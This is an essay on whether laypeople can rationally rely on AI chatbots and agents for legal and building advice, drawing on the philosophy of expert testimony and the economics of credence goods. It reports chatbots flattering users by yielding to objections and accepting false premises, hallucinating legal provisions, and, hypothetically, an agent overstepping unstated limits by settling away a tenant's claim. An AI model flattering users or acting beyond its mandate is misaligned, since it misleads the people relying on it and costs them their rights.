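# Whether people can trust AI agents as experts in law, construction and other fields they cannot judge for themselves

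## Asking for advice that you cannot judge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will answer a question on almost any subject, and people now ask them questions they used to take to a solicitor, a builder or a doctor. Someone who works in the field can usually tell whether the answer is right. A layperson, meaning anyone without training in that field, even if they are an expert in another, mostly cannot, and often does not know how to ask the question properly. Whether it is reasonable to act on the answer anyway depends on how often these systems are right, how much harm a mistake would do, what checks the person can make and what they would have done without the chatbot.

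A tenant in England who has moved out may find that the landlord is keeping the whole deposit, citing damage. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), a release from the British legal charity JUSTICE, quotes a similar prompt from a real user: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" The obvious dispute is over the stains and the cleaning bill. The tenant may also have a second claim, unrelated to the state of the flat, but will not ask about it without having heard of the rule behind it. *Make a tenancy deposit compensation claim*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, explains that a landlord must register the deposit with a protection scheme within 30 days of receiving it and give the tenant written information about the scheme in the same period. Shelter's *Section 214 claims* adds that if the landlord missed either step, a court must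 award the tenant between one and three times the deposit, which is £1,200 to £3,600 on a deposit of £1,200.

A homeowner who wants to turn two rooms into one might ask whether the wall between them can come out. The wall may or may not support part of the house, sometimes a part that nobody can see from either room. *Internal walls*, from Planning Portal, the website that handles planning applications in England, leaves that judgement to a structural engineer or surveyor.

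Neither person knows what to ask or whether the answer is right. The *Legal services market study* (2016) by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, found that people may not recognise that their problem is a legal one, and that they may be unable to judge the quality of the service they then buy.

A person can know what to ask without being able to check the answer, and vice versa. Suppose a friend tells the tenant to ask about deposit protection. That is a good question, but the tenant may still be unable to judge the answer. The government's guide, *Tenancy deposit protection* (2026), says the court "may" order the landlord to pay up to three times the deposit, while Shelter's page for advisers says "must", with a minimum of one times the deposit. The statute says "must", but a tenant comparing the two pages would have to read it to find that out. Conversely,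 a tenant who would never have thought of the question can settle the main fact quickly once somebody raises it, by asking the deposit protection schemes whether any of them holds the deposit.

Plenty of people know to ask whether a wall is load-bearing, but almost none of them could tell if the answer was wrong. *Ask the Builder*, a column in the American newspaper The Spokesman-Review, recommends having AI write the specification for a job so that every contractor bids on the same work. It then suggests paying a professional for 15 minutes to check that the specification is correct. Patrick Barone, a Michigan defence attorney interviewed in Straight Arrow's *ChatGPT told him he wouldn't face charges. Then came the arrest warrant*, has handled drink-driving cases for 35 years and uses AI on them because he can both ask good questions and check the answers. He would not use it to draft an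 estate plan, because he is a layperson in that field despite his law degree.

### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from qualities that show only in use, such as the taste of a meal. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a further class in 1973, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Their typical example was repair work. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe it, the customer can see afterwards whether the fault has gone away, but not whether the remedy was the right one or more than the job needed. (Most of their paper concerns the temptation this creates for the seller.)

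Much legal and building advice belongs in that last class. A tenant whose landlord gives in and returns half the deposit cannot tell from the payment whether a better letter would have recovered all of it, or whether the landlord also owed a penalty. A homeowner who has a wall replaced with a steel beam can see that the ceiling stays up. But the beam should normally also withstand 30 minutes of fire, according to Planning Portal, and once it is covered with plasterboard, only a fire would show the owner whether it can.

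The *Legal services market study* treats some legal work as something a client can judge afterwards, and notes that clients can often judge the service around the advice, such as whether the lawyer kept them up to date. Chatbots do very well on this kind of service. They reply immediately at any hour and explain a term as many times as the client likes. A layperson who rates advisers on service will therefore rate a chatbot highly, whether or not its advice is good.

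The prose is part of the same problem, because it can be faultless when the content is wrong. A language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots, is a very large mathematical function that developers have adjusted, using an enormous quantity of text, until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. It writes an answer by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next fragment, picking one and adding it to the text. Developers also train the model on people's ratings and on problems with checkable solutions, and many products let it search the web, which makes answers much more accurate than prediction alone would. But the same procedure produces both correct and incorrect sentences, and the style of a legal letter is far easier to learn than the deadline that belongs in it, because the style recurs in millions of documents, while the deadline may appear in few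 of them or may have changed since. In the extreme case, called a hallucination, the model makes a fluent statement with no basis at all, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. Fluency in a subject is at least weak evidence that a human adviser has studied it, but it is close to no evidence of knowledge in a language model, which writes fluently regardless.

Mary Warner, a New Jersey defence attorney, told Straight Arrow about a client who had picked up another customer's phone in a bar and tried to send himself money from it. The transfers failed, and ChatGPT told him that he would not face prosecution because without a transfer there was no victim. By the time he reached Warner's office, there was a warrant out for his arrest. Warner said that people want the law to be logical and it often isn't. The client missed the error because he could judge the advice only by whether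 it sounded sensible, and it did. This is one lawyer's story about one client, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Information, advice and delegation

"Asking an AI" can mean asking for information, asking for advice or handing over a task. The tenant asks for information when they ask what a deposit protection scheme is, and for advice on their own case when they ask whether to accept the landlord's offer of half. They could also hand the dispute to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps rather than only replying to a message, and let it write to the landlord, negotiate and file a claim. Similarly, the homeowner could ask what "load-bearing" means, ask whether the wall is load-bearing, or have an agent draw up the specification, order the beam and book the builder.

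An error in general information does no harm until somebody applies it, and that person may notice that it doesn't fit. Advice removes some of that protection because it includes a judgement that a rule applies to the person's situation, and the adviser may not have the facts. Brandan Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. A chatbot may well find the clause on late delivery, but it has no record of how she responded to the supplier about the delay unless she mentions it. A lawyer would ask, because she could lose the right to cancel by agreeing to wait. Without that information, the chatbot could describe the contract accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion for her.

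When people delegate a task to an agent, they lose the chance to question its answer before it acts. An agent that accepts half the deposit "in full and final settlement" may have ended the tenant's claim, and the tenant may never have seen the reasoning. Some of these acts are hard to undo, and demolishing a wall is even harder to undo. The public seems to see the difference between advice and action. In research published in June 2026 by the Legal Services Board, the regulator for legal services in England and Wales, people were broadly positive about AI legal tools but named protections they would not give up. One was that a tool should take no consequential step without first getting their informed consent (*AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*).

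The few figures available suggest that most people still ask AI for advice and then act for themselves. KKCO 11 News' *59% of home and mortgage shoppers used AI in the past year* (2026) reports a Bankrate survey of Americans who had shopped for a home or mortgage in the past year. In that survey, 59% had used AI at some point in the process, but only 4% had used it to complete a mortgage application. The 4% figure is a rough proxy, because filling in a form with a chatbot's help is not quite the same as having the chatbot do it for you.

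### How many people ask

JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, collected the best evidence on legal questions by asking people what they had done rather than what they might do. Their survey, described in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, covered 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among 18 to 24-year-olds and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The sample matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but it came from Prolific, an online research panel. People who take surveys online probably use chatbots more than average, so the national figure may have been somewhat lower.

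Only 6% of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, though they were less likely to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Some already had a solicitor and used the chatbot to check up on them. One asked what to make of a conveyancing solicitor who had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". This is an odd arrangement, because a person who cannot judge their solicitor's work is asking a chatbot, whose work they also cannot judge, to do it for them. It may still be useful if the two tend to make different mistakes.

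In October 2026, Rose (2026) reported in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* that 39% of UK adults would consider doing this, but only 8% had asked a chatbot for legal advice. The figures come from Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a July survey of 2,000 people for a price-comparison site, and the 39% combines those who answered "definitely" and "maybe". Among people who would consider AI over some kind of professional, 29% gave as a reason that the advice "can be easily verified", but people cannot easily verify much of the legal advice they receive. Of all adults, 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice, on any subject, without checking it with anyone. In the United States, nearly one adult in four has used AI to answer a legal question, according to a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio that Davies cites.

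The figures for building work come from companies that sell repairs or insurance. HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI to help them* reports that 23% of UK adults had used AI to look up home maintenance or repair instructions as of February 2025. Aviva's *AI meets DIY* (2026) reports that 50% had used it for help with home repairs by late 2025. The pollsters asked different questions, so the two figures don't reliably show how much use grew, although some growth is likely. Most of the jobs are small, such as unclogging a drain or bleeding a radiator, but 10% of Aviva's respondents had used AI for help with rewiring a light fitting or replacing a socket, and 8% for a fuse box or circuit breaker. Aviva also reports that 70% completed the task successfully. Householders can usually tell whether they have unclogged a drain, but those who report success with a fuse box may mean only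 that the lights came on.

### What people lose by not asking

None of this is a reason to avoid chatbots, because the alternative is often no advice at all. In late 2023 the Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals' handling of legal issues in England and Wales* collected more than 18,000 responses. Of people with a legal issue, 52% got expert help, 11% got help only from non-professionals such as friends and family, and 38% got none. A fifth of those without help thought that nobody provides it for their kind of problem. Among people whose issue was contentious and had ended, the Board estimated that 32% had an unmet legal need, mostly because they never got expert help. Poorer Americans are worse off. The Legal Services Corporation, the main funder of civil legal aid in the United States, reports in its statement *LSC says $2 billion needed* that they received no help, or not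 enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, and that the organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them.

Home repairs also have a shortage, though more of trust than of supply. Citizens Advice's *Home repair problems hit one in four homeowners* draws on a survey of 5,000 UK adults in February and March 2026. Among people who had arranged repairs in the previous 18 months, 28% had done work themselves because they didn't think they could find a trustworthy trader, and 26% had put repairs off or avoided them for the same reason. Someone who would do the job alone anyway may well do it better with a chatbot's help.

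However, the people who now use chatbots for legal problems generally have other places to turn. JUSTICE found that they were younger than non-users, more often male and more often in work, and already used more sources of help. Unmet need is therefore a strong reason to think AI advice could be valuable, but it explains less well who benefits at present.

The tenant would also lose the deposit by doing nothing, whereas the homeowner can leave the wall alone until they have the money for a structural engineer. *Planning for removing a load bearing wall*, a guide from the tradespeople directory Checkatrade, estimates that an engineer costs around £400 for a job like this. For the tenant, the deposit protection schemes offer free dispute resolution, and a chatbot that only mentioned this would have provided valuable information that is easy to confirm.

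## What a layperson can go on when deciding whom to believe

If a chatbot tells the tenant that the landlord owes a penalty for failing to protect the deposit, the tenant lacks the legal knowledge to test the claim. The same would be true if a solicitor said it, yet few people think it foolish to believe a solicitor. Philosophers have tried to explain why it isn't foolish, mostly with doctors, scientists and mechanics in mind. Their explanations depend on facts about human experts, and some of those facts do not hold for language models.

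### Why it can be rational to believe an expert

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) points out that he believes far more than he could ever check, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim just by having good reasons to think that somebody else does. These reasons concern the expert, for instance that she has studied the subject long and systematically, and are not evidence for the claim itself. A tenant's case against a landlord, for example, gets no stronger when the tenant learns that a solicitor has looked into it. Hardwig thinks it is still rational for the tenant to believe the solicitor, even if they could not follow the solicitor's reasoning, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society came to know more.

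Hardwig expects people who think everything through for themselves to form cruder and less reliable beliefs, even though doing so sounds more responsible. He thinks even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and then make their own diagnosis.

A claim may pass through many people before it reaches the layperson, but Hardwig argues that the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. For example, a solicitor may rely on a textbook whose author read the statute. A chatbot can also be part of the chain, and if it links to the page it used, the layperson can trace the claim back a step. If the chatbot hallucinates a court case, nobody in the chain has evidence that the case exists.

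Hardwig's main reason for believing experts is that they have carried out the necessary inquiry. This reason is also hard to apply to a language model, which may have run a careful search or may have produced the answer from patterns in its training text. The tenant needs a different reason to believe the answer, namely that the system usually answers this kind of question correctly.

### Trust and reliance

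Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), uses "trust" more narrowly than people do when they talk of trusting a chatbot. She reserves the word for depending on someone's good will. A person can rely on someone's habits, fears or self-interest without supposing any good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Shoppers can keep using a shop they no longer trust because they count on the owner's concern for profit. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many philosophers would say nobody trusts a chair, although people depend on chairs all the time.

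Whether anyone can trust a chatbot in Baier's sense depends on whether a chatbot can have good will, but the tenant can rely on it as the neighbours relied on Kant, without settling that question. They might also rely on its developer as shoppers rely on the shopkeeper, but with less assurance than the comparison suggests. A bad shop loses trade because customers usually notice when food makes them ill, but a tenant may never notice bad advice.

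Reliance means acting on advice, whether or not one has good reason to trust it. Researchers who study how people use machines also speak of calibrated trust, which depends on how often the adviser is right about a given kind of question, not on the adviser's good will. A tenant with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's explanation of what a deposit scheme is but still get a second opinion on whether to settle.

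Baier's account becomes more useful when an AI agent acts for someone. She analyses trust as letting someone else look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well, because normal people recognise such limits without being told. An agent that negotiates for the tenant also has discretion, and the tenant relies on it to recognise unstated limits. Even with perfect knowledge of the law, the agent could fail to recognise that it shouldn't give up the penalty claim in return for a quick refund.

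### Judging by the arguments

Hardwig concedes that a layperson may have no way to choose between the best experts when they disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the case of a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The tenant is in that position if the letting agent denies the chatbot's claim that the landlord owes a penalty. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: each side's arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by the people who certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

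Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, agrees that people use such evidence and that it is the right evidence to look at, but argues that using it well already takes expertise. He thinks it will help novices who trust the right people find more of them, but will do little for those who start out trusting the wrong ones.

A novice can seldom follow an expert's argument, because only a specialist can assess most of the steps. But Goldman thinks the novice can learn something from how two experts debate. If one answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the likeliest explanation may be that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Levy thinks a well-prepared debater will beat a genuine expert every time unless the expert is also good at debating. A modest part of Goldman's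 proposal survives, since Levy accepts that a debate can expose somebody who knows very little.

When a chatbot argues well, knowledge may not be the best explanation, because a language model can produce a rebuttal to any point within seconds, even if the point is correct.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) measured how laypeople respond to such prose. They prepared 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on Reddit, and got a short answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and from a lawyer who specialised in the area. Each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Among 50 people who did not know who wrote each answer, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. When another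 50 people saw each answer labelled as written by an AI or a lawyer, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, a smaller gap that could easily be chance.

In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They did slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time.

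It is unclear why readers preferred ChatGPT. Its answers averaged 124 words, against 170 for the lawyers', and were harder to read according to a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken difficulty for quality. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the lawyers, because there were only three of them, they worked unpaid, and lawyers rarely give clients one-paragraph answers.

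More importantly, the researchers did not assess whether any of the advice was correct, so the preference might have been justified. One of their published examples suggests that it sometimes wasn't. A homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence and its colour. ChatGPT advised complying and cited several provisions, including section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which in fact deals with agreements between developers and councils. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

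In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from AI models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers knew the correct answers and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

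On the exam questions, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher probability only 59% to 60% of the time (unrelated to the 0.59 above). The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which users do not normally see, favored the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. When participants rejected the model's multiple-choice answer and picked their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. This supports Hardwig's warning about thinking for oneself, even when the adviser is poor.

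People were less confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am not sure". Their judgements were noticeably more accurate when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. Chatbots could therefore help users a good deal by expressing doubt when they are likely to be wrong. But a layperson can't tell from a single answer whether such wording signals a likely error or is just a habit of phrasing.

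Both groups of researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current models make far fewer mistakes, so somebody who believes the answer will now be right more often. But the remaining errors may be no easier to spot, since they are equally well written and people have less reason to look for them after a long run of correct answers.

An argument can still help a layperson if it contains a claim they can check. Goldman calls such claims exoteric, and those that only specialists can assess esoteric. If the chatbot's case against the landlord depends on the claim that no scheme holds the deposit, the tenant can ask the schemes. Asking a chatbot which facts its conclusion depends on is therefore useful even for someone who cannot judge the legal reasoning.

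### Agreement among experts

Two experts who agree can be more credible than one, but Goldman shows that this depends on how the second came to agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement doesn't make his claims more credible, any more than hearing a rumour four times makes the rumour more likely to be true.

He makes the point precisely with probabilities. A novice who hears one expert assert a claim should multiply the odds they gave it by a ratio: how likely the expert would be to assert it if it were true, divided by how likely if it were false. When a second expert agrees, the novice should multiply again, by

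$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first asserts the claim and it is true})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first asserts the claim and it is false})}$$

If the second expert always repeats the first, the probability that they agree is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the odds do not change. The odds also stay the same if the second expert repeats the first only 40% of the time, provided they do so equally often whether the first is right or wrong. Suppose the tenant starts at even odds and consults a solicitor who would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. If the solicitor asserts it, the tenant should be 80% confident. A second, equally good solicitor who independently reaches the same view raises that to 94%, but a colleague who just repeats the first one's view leaves it at 80%.

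Levy objects that outsiders cannot judge how independent experts are. Scientists have to rely on one another for most of what they know, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they do so too much. People who reject climate science can therefore accept that most experts disagree with them but blame groupthink. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice should assume experts are independent unless there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often share influences. But he noted that experts need not be fully independent, as long as the second would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake. A novice can often reasonably expect this of people who have reason to criticise each other, such as opposing lawyers. So if the landlord's own solicitor concedes a point, the tenant can be fairly sure of it.

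Levy's objection is strongest where somebody is working hard to mislead the public, as in disputes over climate change. It is weaker for deposit protection, because hardly anyone has a reason to publish false accounts of it. A tenant who already trusts a housing charity can extend that trust to a chatbot whose answer matches the charity's website, and Levy thinks such evidence is useful for extending trust in this way.

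With AI, apparent agreement often has a single origin. If a chatbot cites five web pages, four of them may have copied the fifth. Chatbots from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so a second one may repeat the first one's error. A chatbot that has just been given a solicitor's email is also poorly placed to give an independent opinion on it. The people in JUSTICE's survey who asked a chatbot about their solicitor's work would have learned more by describing the facts and asking their question before showing it the solicitor's answer.

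### Appraisal by those who certify experts

Most people go by experts' qualifications and never compare their opinions. Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement among experts, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A profession could therefore certify its members in something that doesn't work. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that American mental health professionals had plenty of credentials and little proven expertise. Asking one expert about another doesn't solve the problem either because, as Hardwig observes, it only adds another expert whom the layperson has to trust.

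The chain needs to reach something the layperson can see for themselves. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), gives the example of aeronautical engineers. He can barely understand what they say about aeroplanes, but he can see that planes rarely crash. He therefore trusts the discipline as a whole, and so trusts the licences it gives individual engineers.

A chatbot has no licence, and its closest equivalent to a qualification is a test score. An exam result is stronger evidence of a person's competence than of a model's. Someone who can answer hard questions on housing law can almost certainly also read a date off a contract, and will notice that the client lives in Scotland, where the deposit rules differ. Examiners do not need to test for these abilities because people who know the law nearly always have them. In language models these abilities go together less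 reliably, so a model that passes the exam may still fail at something nobody thought to test. The developer may also replace the model within months, and the old score is little evidence of how the new one will perform, so the new one has to be tested too.

### Interests, bias and flattery

Hardwig says a layperson may reject an expert's view if the expert is lying, protecting colleagues or has a stake in the outcome. These reasons matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument. They are also among the easier ones for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies.

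Even when a novice knows that an expert has an interest, judging how much it has distorted the advice may again take expertise. A bias shared by a whole field is worse, because every expert the novice might consult has it. But Goldman's rule is only comparative. If one of two experts has a motive to mislead and the other apparently has none, a novice with nothing else to go on should favour the second. The letting agent works for the landlord, so on this rule the tenant should lean towards the chatbot.

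A builder who looks at the wall may gain by recommending more work than it needs, which is the usual temptation with credence goods. A chatbot has an advantage here because it earns nothing from the sale of a steel beam. But its developer wants people to come back, and trains the model partly on their ratings. People may well give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so this training can teach a model to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A model can become flattering without anyone intending it, so a layperson who looks for a motive may not find one.

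Flattery in legal advice can consist of accepting whatever the question assumes. One question used by Schneiders and colleagues came from someone whose father had got stuck on a speed bump while driving and then received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". No Act has that name, but ChatGPT accepted it and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer worked out that the ticket had probably come under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which would make it a different offence, and added that the penalty was a fine of up to £1,000. This is a single answer from a 2024 model, and it might equally be an ordinary hallucination, which the asker could not tell apart from flattery.

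Flattery also makes it less useful to test a chatbot's answer by objecting to it, a check that works well on people. If the tenant raises an objection and a solicitor gives way, the objection was probably good, since a solicitor would normally defend a correct view. A chatbot that gives way to any firm objection is as likely to agree when the tenant is wrong as when the tenant is right, so under Goldman's formula its agreement does not change the odds. A tenant who writes "surely my landlord can't do this" should therefore put less weight on a yes than one who described the facts neutrally.

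### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. He argues that novices can use it even if they could not judge the expert's answers when they were given, because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could assess at first. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it but can tell whether it runs after the repair. If an expert repeatedly finds a remedy that works among thousands of possible ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

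Goldman admits that experts' track records are often hard to obtain. Jurors, for example, cannot investigate expert witnesses. But a novice does not need a record for every expert, because a few with proven records can vouch for others and train them.

An AI system's track record could in principle be a better guide than any human adviser's. Researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody could do with a local builder, and everyone who uses that version in the same product is consulting much the same system. People's own experience with an AI system is a much less reliable guide. It comes mainly from tasks where mistakes are easy to notice, such as recipes, emails and blocked drains, and success at these is only weak evidence that the system will be right about a fire rating or a limitation period.

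A user's personal record of a chatbot's answers also leaves out the mistakes the user never discovers, so it is likely to make the chatbot look better than it is, especially for credence goods. To calibrate their trust, the tenant needs a record of how the chatbot did on questions like their own, compiled by somebody who could tell whether the answers were right.

### Fields with a test that outsiders can apply

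How much a track record can help depends on the field. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can judge its results, and "subtle" if it takes expertise to tell good results from bad. Car repair is obvious, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Abstract expressionist painting is probably subtle, since outsiders often cannot tell a great work from a child's. A subtle field can gain credibility when an obvious field depends on it. For example, outsiders can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that their reactors work.

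Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island, and he thinks morality and aesthetics may be two of them. In such a field, people can choose advisers only by their own judgement of the subject, so those with bad judgement will tend to choose bad advisers, who then make their judgement worse. A flattering chatbot could have the same effect on someone who never chose an adviser, by adapting its answers to the views they already held. Nguyen also describes cognitive swamps, fields that are not quite islands but have tests so obscure that they can function like islands for a time, as high-end finance may have done before the mortgage crash.

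As with aeronautical engineering, a layperson has good reason to trust the building industry and its qualifications, because houses rarely fall down. However, this is evidence about a whole industry over decades, and a homeowner wants to know about one wall. Some faults in a single job show immediately, such as a door that doesn't close, but an undersized beam may sag slowly over years and damp may take several winters to appear. The industry's good record is also the work of engineers, builders and inspectors, so it isn't evidence that a chatbot trained on their textbooks is reliable.

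Law is harder for an outsider to judge. Anyone can find out who won a case, but the result depends partly on how strong the case was, so a good lawyer can lose and a bad one can win. Many disputes also settle, so no court decides who was right. Parts of law have a quick test, such as checking whether a scheme holds the deposit, so law as a whole is probably closer to a swamp than to an island.

Many practical problems also cross several fields. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whose argument Nguyen discusses in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy* (2018), holds that modern practical reasoning is spread over so many specialisms that nobody can assess all of it. Removing a wall can involve structural engineering, fire safety, planning law and the rules on walls shared with neighbours. Much of a chatbot's appeal is that it will answer questions on all of these. But a homeowner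 who has confirmed its answer on planning permission has learned very little about whether it is right about the beam needed to replace the wall.

Mistakes in building can take years to show, and this delay also matters more for AI than for builders. If a beam that a homeowner chose on a chatbot's advice begins to sag in 2032, the homeowner will have learned something about a model that its developer probably withdrew years earlier. A builder who made the same mistake may still be working in the area, so the homeowner can warn the neighbours.

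## How relying on AI compares with hiring a tradesperson

People let electricians rewire their homes and solicitors draft their wills without being able to judge the work, and few would call this unreasonable. Extending the same trust to an AI system because it is at least as competent assumes that competence is what makes it reasonable to hire the electrician or solicitor. If other things also make it reasonable, an AI could be just as competent and still be riskier to rely on.

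Suppose a homeowner knows that two electricians are equally skilled. One gives a written quote and a guarantee, and has traded from the same address for 20 years. The other wants cash and won't give a surname. Nearly everyone would hire the first, because a skilled electrician can still cut corners or bill for work he hasn't done, and even a careful one sometimes makes a mistake that somebody has to pay for.

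Competence matters for more than avoiding mistakes. Using data from the German Automobile Association's checks on garages, Rasch and Waibel (2015) found that competent garages had less incentive to overcharge. Competition between garages also reduced the incentive, while financial trouble and a low concern for reputation increased it. A customer who knew only that a garage was competent would therefore lack most of the information relevant to whether it will overcharge.

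### Three ways to cheat a customer

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, traced the problem to two features of repair work. The customer doesn't know what the job needs, and it is usually cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the repair, since a mechanic who has already taken the gearbox apart may as well mend it. The person who decides what the car needs therefore also earns money from supplying it. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in this position tend to prescribe too much work, even when they compete. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, proved a version of this by showing that a model with two garages has no equilibrium without fraud. Customers in the model can get a second diagnosis, but this takes time and trouble, and the garages don't know how much any given customer minds.

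Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways to cheat. A builder can do too much work, such as fitting a steel beam in place of a wall that held nothing up. He can do too little, such as fitting a beam that is too light. Or he can do the right work but overcharge for it, by billing for a heavier beam than he fitted.

How an expert is tempted to cheat depends on what the customer can see. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage customer who pays only if the car runs afterwards but cannot see what the mechanic did. If a small repair is enough, a dishonest mechanic would do it and bill for a large one, because actually doing the large one would raise his costs without raising the bill. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he hasn't done, but he may replace parts that were fine if that earns him more.

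Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone can keep sellers honest under three conditions. Customers must be alike, it must be impractical to get the diagnosis from one firm and the repair from another, and the market must have either verifiability or liability. Verifiability means that customers can see and prove which work the seller did, though they may still not know whether they needed it. Liability means that the seller has to solve the problem.

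With verifiability, a seller can make himself trustworthy by setting prices that earn the same profit on every job. If a small repair costs the garage £200 and a large one £600, it can charge £300 and £700. It makes £100 either way, so it gains nothing by lying about which repair the car needs, and customers who understand this will prefer it to other garages. With liability, a single fixed price is enough. The garage receives the same amount whatever it says and has to get the car running, so it does the cheapest repair that works.

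If the market has neither, the seller does the cheap job and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they pay very little or stay away.

Real markets meet these conditions only in part. Customers are never all alike, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge, and liability for repairs is hard to enforce. A poor repair may hold for some time, and when it fails, the cause may be something else, such as the owner's carelessness. The homeowner whose beam starts to sag after six years would find it hard to hold any builder liable.

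### An experiment on what keeps sellers honest

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students, who played for real money in groups of four sellers and four buyers. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had a small or a large problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. The small treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while the large one cost 6 and solved either. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers decided whether to trade. If a buyer declined, buyer and seller each received 1.6 points.

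With neither verifiability nor liability, a selfish seller always supplies the small treatment and charges the price of the large one, *p*. It solves the buyer's problem half the time, so the buyer can expect to gain

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 - p = 5 - p$$

This beats 1.6 only if *p* is 3 or less, since prices were whole numbers. But at a price of 3 the seller makes 1 point, which is less than 1.6, so purely selfish players would never trade. With liability, the buyer is certain to gain 10 and will pay up to 8. The seller's average cost is 4, so both can gain from trading. The theory predicts an equally good result with verifiability, where sellers charge 6 and 10 and so make 4 points on either treatment.

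The researchers ran 16 versions of the game, with and without liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and the chance for buyers to recognise a seller they had dealt with before. The results without competition or recognition were:

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Large problems given the small treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
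| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

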